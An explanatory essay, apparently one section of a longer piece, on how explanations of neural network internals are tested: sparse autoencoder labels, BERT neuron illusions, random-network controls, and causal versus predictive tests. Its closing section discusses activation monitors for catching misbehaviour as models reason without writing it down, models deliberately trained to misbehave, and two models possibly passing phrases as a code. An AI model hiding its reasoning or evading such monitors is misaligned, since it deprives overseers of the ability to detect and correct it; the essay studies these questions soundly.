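The revised forecast accommodates the speed-up, so it deserves no credit for predicting it, but it can earn credit from what happens next. Members of the group now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If that happens, the result will favour someone who said 65% over someone who said 10% by a factor of 6.5, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the person who said 10% by a factor of about 2.6. The group's forecast for AI researchers in 2027 is conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately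 slowing development. The group stated this condition in advance rather than inventing it after a failure, but if development does slow, people may disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial enough to excuse a miss.

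## How should explanations of a model's internals be tested?

Researchers can test an explanation of an existing model's internals right away and as often as they like, whereas they can't test a forecast about next year's models until those models exist. This makes explanations easy to check, but it also lets researchers keep adjusting an explanation until it fits the results.

### How a feature gets its label

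When a language model processes a text, its internal units (neurons) take on numerical values called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent and how they affect the output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They recorded activations from the middle of the model and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations x as

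x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The training method favours solutions in which most features are inactive. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and gave it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated from 0 to 3 how well the label matched texts on which the feature was active. Finally, the researchers changed the feature's activation and checked whether the model's output changed in a way that fit the label.

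Researchers can fit an explanation to the data when they choose a label after seeing the top texts, and again when they choose which of the many features to write about. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their first examples for being straightforward, and that these do not represent all the features. Their rating also covers only texts on which the feature was active, so a feature that responded to only one in ten mentions of the bridge could still get a perfect rating.

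A search through so many features will also turn up some matches by luck. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that none of these has anything to do with bridges, but each of a feature's top texts has a 5% chance of mentioning one anyway. The top five texts would then all mention bridges for about one feature in three million, or about four features in total. Twenty matches out of twenty would practically never happen by luck. But if the twenty texts are near copies of one another, they may provide little more evidence than a single text.

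### Song titles in BERT

A neuron's label can fit every example in one collection of texts and fail in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles. In another, of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles.

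The researchers saw this in other neurons too, finding an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections, according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of such work.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrow range of English sentences in each collection. A neuron's top sentences may share a topic only because of what else is in the collection. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and those in Chile are in a desert, but latitude measures neither mountains nor deserts. The researchers also found some patterns that held across collections, so the illusion does not mean that BERT's activations are meaningless.

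Holding out half of the first collection would not have revealed the problem, because the top sentences in the held-out half would probably have been song titles too. A test of whether a model recognises cancer has the same weakness if the held-out slides come from the same hospital as the training slides. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responded to this advice by counting the sources of its top examples, and found that each set came from at least two parts of a large, varied collection of texts. Two sources are better than one, but still few given that the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed across four. The paper also argues that its neurons were less likely to mislead because each helps to predict one particular next token, a more definite role than most neurons have.

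Sparse autoencoders have not solved the problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some looked significant by chance, as in the study of infant training.

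An AI researcher can run a similar check by applying the same analysis to a network with random parameters. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the model's parameters. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran the check on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They found that sparse autoencoders produce features that seem interpretable even when the transformer's parameters are random.

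*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers analyse the trained network and B random ones with the same method, and count the number m of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which measures how surprising the trained network's result would be if it were just another random network, is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

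With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One of the paper's experiments used a probe, a simple classifier designed to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes on BERT's activations at each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 versions with random parameters at any of them.

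A probe can beat guessing even on a random network, because the network still turns different words into different activations, and the probe can learn for itself that "terrible" usually appears in negative reviews. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probe is right 75% of the time on the trained network and 73% of the time on random ones, give or take 2 points. A score of 75% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it is not unusual for a random network. In Mayo's terms, beating 50% was not a severe test of the claim that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

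The result also doesn't show that BERT failed to learn this. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers, and a larger test might have detected it. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers clearly beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is available from the words themselves.

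A control can also keep part of the trained network. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. The model's initial representations of the names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept these representations but randomised the layers after them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. In the fully trained model, the later layers raised it slightly. Training had therefore put much of the geographic information into the initial representations.

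However, a random network is a weak baseline. Doing better than this baseline shows that training made a difference, but the explanation's label may still be wrong.

### Scoring a description on unseen text

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score a written description of a neuron. It has three steps:

1. A language model receives some texts, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
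2. A language model receives the description and some new texts without the activations, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the estimated and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and estimates unrelated to the real values score 0.

The description scores well only if it predicts activations other than those used to write it, so a description that merely fits chance features of a few examples should score poorly. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

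A description's score depends on which texts the researchers use. If most of the texts strongly activate the neuron, a description can score well while missing everything that activates the neuron weakly. If all the texts come from one source, the description may hold only for that source, as with the song titles.

Two descriptions can also score almost equally well when the things they describe usually occur together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might respond to men. On similar texts, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" would get the same score.

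Adding a few exceptions may not help much. Suppose the neuron responds only to men, and half the people in the test texts are men and half are doctors. Suppose also that the descriptions "man" and "doctor" disagree in 5% of cases, split evenly between female doctors and men with other jobs. The wrong description, "doctor", would still score 0.90. Researchers could separate the two descriptions far more easily with a small test containing only these exceptions.

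A description that correctly predicts a neuron's activations may not tell us what the neuron does. In 2023 Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions that Bills's method had produced for GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the researchers found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

A newer method describes a whole list of activations at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the better the score. But this rewards text that helps the second model, whether or not it is true. The two models might come to use certain phrases as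 a code, or the first might add plausible details that the second ignores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with other methods. They also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using other methods. This test can reveal false explanations because whoever trained the model knows what the agents should find. It is less clear how well the results carry over to problems that nobody planted.

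### Brackets and two possible rules

The tests so far predict activations. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could succeed by either of two rules:

- Accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Accept a string if its brackets are also properly nested, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner.

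The counting rule and the nesting rule agreed on every training string. For example, both accept `(())` and reject `))`. They disagree on `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes one too early. The researchers kept 1,000 strings like this for the final test, where accepting them showed that a model followed the counting rule and rejecting them showed that it followed the nesting rule.

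The models differed in their number of layers, some other training settings and their random starting points. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so an ordinary held-out test could not have told them apart. But some accepted all 1,000 unfamiliar strings, while others rejected nearly all of them. A group of 18 one-layer models based their answers on the first bracket alone.

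The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention heads, using only familiar strings. An attention head is a part of a transformer that weights each earlier token to control how much of that token's information it passes on. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. A model that tracks such positions has the information it needs to apply the nesting rule, so the researchers predicted that models with at least one such head would follow that rule.

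Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. The prediction correctly identified 68% of all the models that did so. But Li and colleagues calculated these figures on the whole population they had studied, so they also ran a held-out test, fitting on 150 models and testing on 120, and repeated it 50 times. In a harder version, they held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind.

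| Basis of the prediction | Random held-out models | Models with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a head that tracks early closings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about the model's attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, without looking inside | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the easier test, examining the models' attention heads was less useful than knowing the settings used to train them. Depth alone reveals a lot, for example, because no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. When the combination of settings was new, the settings were nearly useless, but the attention heads still helped. This is the better evidence that the heads carry information the settings don't, though only six combinations produced both kinds of model and could be scored. The researchers had also presumably seen many of the models before they defined the heads,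 and holding some out afterwards cannot fully correct for that.

A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. The right question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" starts with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". An attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would get such sentences right, with an AUC of 0.76 on held-out models.

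### Signs that work against what they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted by making every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly, which removed any tracking of early closings. If the heads implemented the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less often after this change.

This happened in models where a head consistently focused on the early closings. But other models had a head that switched its focus depending on how the string ended, and those models followed the nesting rule more often after the change. The second type of head was just as good a sign of the rule, but it seemed to make models less likely to follow it. Similarly, a fire engine outside a building is good evidence of a fire, but sending it away would make the fire worse.

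This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, the change tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on unfamiliar strings. In the experiment with English questions, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

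The choice of inputs also matters when researchers test for causes. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the heads did almost nothing.

Removing a part can fail to reveal its role when another part does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Parts A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If we switch off either part, the output stays correct because the other still copies the input. One researcher could report that A alone produces the output and another that B does, and both explanations would match every output. But when the input is 0, setting either part to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both parts affect it.

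### Using a known mechanism to predict mistakes

Li's experiment shows that a sign can be useful without being a cause, but causes may still be more reliable signs. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using five tasks and an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong when the questions changed in ways that should not affect the answer, such as a new currency format or added typing errors.

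One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others, such as whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $9. Earlier research had found where the model represents the comparisons it needs to answer. Huang and colleagues' best method checks whether a new answer came from this mechanism. It copies the relevant part of the activations from the new question into the model while the model processes a familiar question. If the mechanism produced the new answer, the copied part should be enough to produce the same answer again. The researchers repeat this with k familiar questions and calculate

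(number of times the same answer appears) / k.

A high value suggests that the answer is correct. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

They compared it with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations on the last token of the question. On the price task, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was as follows:

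| Method | Familiar questions | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the known mechanism | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The probe was best on familiar questions, so an ordinary held-out test would have wrongly favoured it, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the format changed. Across the five tasks, each with two kinds of change, the copying method did best in eight of ten cases and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

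Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, and these do not represent everything that might change in practice. The copying method also requires knowing the mechanism in advance. It did no better than the model's confidence on familiar questions from MMLU, where subjects as different as law and algebra share little more than the multiple-choice format.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is also unusual. With the new currency format, the model was right 91% of the time. A method with an AUC of 0.86 might flag 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Since right answers are so much more common, only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong. The flags could still help decide which answers a person should check.

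Huang and colleagues also found the opposite of Li's fire engines, which illustrate how a part can predict behaviour without causing it. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct, probably because the model computed them properly whether or not the answer was right, and made its mistakes later.

The two claims therefore need different tests. To show that a pattern predicts behaviour, researchers should forecast what happens with models or inputs that they did not use to find the pattern. To show that it causes the behaviour, they should change the pattern and see how the behaviour changes on the kind of inputs the claim is about. A developer who confused the two claims might see that switching heads are a good sign that a bracket model follows the nesting rule, strengthen them to make a model follow the rule, and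 make the model worse.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

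Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

A monitor that warns of misbehaviour can be useful, as Li's heads were, without a correct account of what causes the misbehaviour. Developers can judge it by how much misbehaviour it catches in cases they did not use to build it, and by how many false alarms it raises.

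The team also investigates why models misbehaved in past incidents, and this work does require identifying causes. An investigator who already knows what a model did can easily find activations that seem to explain it. A stronger test is to say in advance which feature of the situation led to the misbehaviour, remove only that feature, and run the model again several times. If the model misbehaves as often as before, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

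Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still pursue the older aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His main example is an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret until ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to between 99% and 100%.

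Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If true, it would be good news for the original programme, but BERT's neuron 221 also seemed easy to interpret until researchers tried other sentences. The hypothesis would be better supported if descriptions of randomly chosen neurons predicted their activations on new kinds of input, and if changing those neurons had the effects the descriptions imply.
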